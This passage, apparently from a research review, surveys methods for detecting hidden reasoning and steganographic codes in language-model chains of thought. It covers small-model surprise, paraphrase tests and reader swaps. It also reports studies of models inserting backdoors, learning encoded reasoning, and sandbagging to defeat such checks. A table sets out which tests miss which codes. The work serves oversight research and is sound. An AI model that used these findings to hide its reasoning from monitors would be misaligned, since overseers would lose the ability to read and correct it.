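If a text skips a step, a small model should be worse at predicting what comes next. *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model* (Ivanova, Wong and colleagues) tests two versions of this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to programming problems. One version measures how unlikely each token is according to QwQ-32B. In the other, QwQ-32B predicts the next sentence, and Claude judges whether the prediction captures the main idea of the real one.

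The researchers created gaps by cutting random passages from the chains of thought. For a harder set, they took texts that Claude had written while following instructions to put a hidden backdoor into its program, and removed the passages that mentioned the backdoor, on average 26 per cent of each text. The task was to distinguish the edited texts from complete texts about honest solutions.

On this harder set, the sentence method reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.925, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen edited text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 92.5 per cent of the time. Token-level surprise did little better than chance. With the random cuts, the sentence method separated edited from honest texts almost perfectly.

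Some of the success on the harder set may not come from detecting gaps. The small model was given only the harmless programming task, and it predicted the backdoor texts worst even before they were edited. Any traces of the plan that survived the editing would also have made those texts harder to predict. A simpler monitor, which judged whether a text skipped steps, flagged 52 per cent of the complete backdoor texts and 13 per cent of the complete honest ones. The random cuts are better evidence of gap detection because they compare the same kind of text with and without gaps.

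Deleting a passage is also only a rough imitation of hidden computation. Claude wrote the deleted steps, and its later sentences may refer back to them. A model that had done a step in its activations might continue more smoothly, which would make the gap harder to detect.

Surprise is less useful for detecting a code. If coded text reads like ordinary text, its arbitrary choices may be no more surprising than the many unpredictable choices in normal writing. The method might still reveal that the visible steps do not lead to the conclusion, but it would not show whether the missing step was in the model's activations or hidden in the wording.

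The tests therefore differ in what they would notice:

| Test | A private code in the text | A step done only in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reader | Yes, if the new reader is capable enough and does not know the code | Sometimes, if the new reader cannot redo the step |
| Paraphrase the text for the same reader | Yes, if the paraphrase breaks the code, but a public code gives the same result | No, because both versions lack the step |
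| Train on paraphrases | Only if the base model can learn the code and the paraphrase breaks it | No |
| Replace the text | No, because ordinary reasoning also suffers | Yes, if the model makes no use of what the text says |
| Measure a small model's surprise | Only indirectly, through a gap in the visible argument | Yes, if the jump is large enough |

A rejection in speculative decoding is another signal of surprise and has the same limits. Exact speculative decoding also leaves any encoding in the finished text intact.

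### How easily models learn to hide reasoning

A private encoding is a serious possibility only if models can learn to reason in one. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares three abilities: hiding a given message in an innocent text, reasoning openly in a code that looks like nonsense, and doing both at once by working through one problem in a text that appears to be about another. Only the third would let a model reason at length without arousing a monitor's suspicion.

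They tried to teach each ability with instructions and examples, with reinforcement learning, and by training models to imitate correct demonstrations. Models generally learned to conceal messages and to write in an open code by all three methods, but instructions and examples mostly failed to teach hidden reasoning, as did reinforcement learning. In the main reinforcement-learning experiment, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model recorded the intermediate values of a hidden calculation with 69 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the two simpler abilities.

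Imitation worked better, but not reliably. The models learned hidden reasoning in six of the 11 combinations of model and task, and in those six they needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training as for hidden messages. In the other five, they had not learned it by the time the researchers stopped training.

When models failed, they recorded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think that the models worked out those early values in their activations and wrote them down, without using the text to compute later ones. They suggest, without having tested it, that the task is difficult because the model has to read its last hidden value, compute the next one, encode it and write a sensible sentence about something else, all in a single pass.

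The one clear exception was a repetitive task with many arbitrary choices, on which models learned hidden reasoning by all three methods. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to learn it from instructions and examples. It got 92 per cent of the hidden problems right, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer without any reasoning. Even though the researchers rewarded only final answers, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters also learned to use an encoding they had described to it, while a much smaller Qwen model did not.

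Schulz and colleagues checked whether models that had succeeded in training relied on their hidden notes by changing one value in the notes and letting the model continue. Beyond the first three or four values, no model returned to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward and others lost track of the sequence. This is good evidence that the notes were part of the calculation, though altering a model's text may itself make it behave oddly.

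The results suggest that innocent-looking hidden reasoning is unlikely to arise by accident in most tasks. The researchers asked or trained the models to produce it, and the hidden calculations were far simpler than planning a serious deception. But they applied their strongest training methods mostly to small and medium-sized models, and tested the leading ones only with instructions and examples. Within each method, the more capable model succeeded, and the tests of leading models date from July 2026, so they do not include the more capable models released since.

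Concealment is also different from privacy. In these experiments, the researchers either supplied the encoding or had the model describe one, so another model could have decoded the text if given the description. A private code also need not look innocuous. Openly coded reasoning, which models learned quickly, would be just as unreadable to a receiver without the key. A monitor would notice something odd but might still not know what the model was thinking.

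The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on strange-looking reasoning. In a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible over long attempts, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. Anthropic saw little sign of deceptive actions in the same review.

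The quoted sample seems to be about a game of solitaire. It is full of card symbols, arrows and skulls, but parts are recognisable as plans for moving particular cards. The blog post's author suspects it is compression rather than a language, which seems plausible. A natural test would be to give the same notes to a comparable model from another family. If that model could continue the game, the shorthand would be messy but readable by models other than the one that wrote it.

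### Signals specific to one model

A text can carry information that is tied to the model that wrote it but isn't in a code only that model can read. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an example called subliminal learning. They had a model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened mainly when the two models were built from the same base model.

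The second model picked up the trait through fine-tuning on the lists, which changed its weights. Putting the lists in its prompt did not have the same effect. A receiver at a splice only reads the prefix, so subliminal learning is not evidence that models can pass private messages this way. But it might affect Anthropic's paraphrase test, which trains the writer's own base model on the writer's text. The copy trained on the original wording could do better even if the text contained no hidden code, because it could pick up useful habits that a paraphrase removes.

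A chain of thought can also show how the model that wrote it tends to behave. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about a passage, first without a chain of thought and then after reading one. Llama-3-8B's chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models' answers.

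Part of this difference comes from comparing different models' answers. The other two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, were harder to predict even from their own chains of thought, which gave gains of 18.4 and 22.3 points, or 20.3 on average. Replacing their own reasoning with Llama's therefore reduced the gain for them by only about 2 points. Hong and Roth found that a model's own reasoning always predicted its answers better than another model's did, but most of the benefit evidently came from information about the question that any of the models could have supplied.

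The remaining information is specific to the model that wrote the text, but GPT-5-mini could use it, so it is not private. Suppose one model rounds 40.5 bags of pencils up to 41 and another rounds down to 40. A chain of thought that includes "round up" helps a reader predict the first model's answer more than the second's, even though anyone can understand it. A private code would make the result depend on which model reads the text. Hong and Roth varied which model wrote the text and which model's answers had to be predicted, but GPT-5-mini was the only reader in this comparison.

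Some of the benefit may also come from answer leakage. In one published example, the model writes in its chain of thought that the passage doesn't mention the office that the new question is about. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicts that the model will decline to answer.

### Shared codes and codes in the content

Models trained separately may still share a code, in which case switching to a different reader would not detect it. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* acknowledges that two models could independently discover the same natural way to hide information. The loan summaries show how this might happen, since the base model understood the signal without any training on it.

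An experimenter can also miss an encoding by choosing the wrong task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in worked solutions but left the numbers readable. Another model could still use the solutions to answer the original problems, so the gap on that task was close to zero. But the gap was large when the task was to tell whether the writer had mentioned that it was being tested. The tests reported for most splices measure only correct answers. They would have missed the second gap, and they provide little evidence about hidden information on other subjects.

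A capable writer might hide its advantage by deliberately doing badly when it reads its own text. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because the writer would have to match the score of a reader of unknown ability. Using several readers, or keeping their identities secret, would make it harder still.

Finally, a model may encode information in its choice between equally good arguments, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that choice. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in every case they could measure, paraphrasing failed to remove codes of this kind. But interleaving the writing model with a second model greatly reduced how much information one known code could carry.
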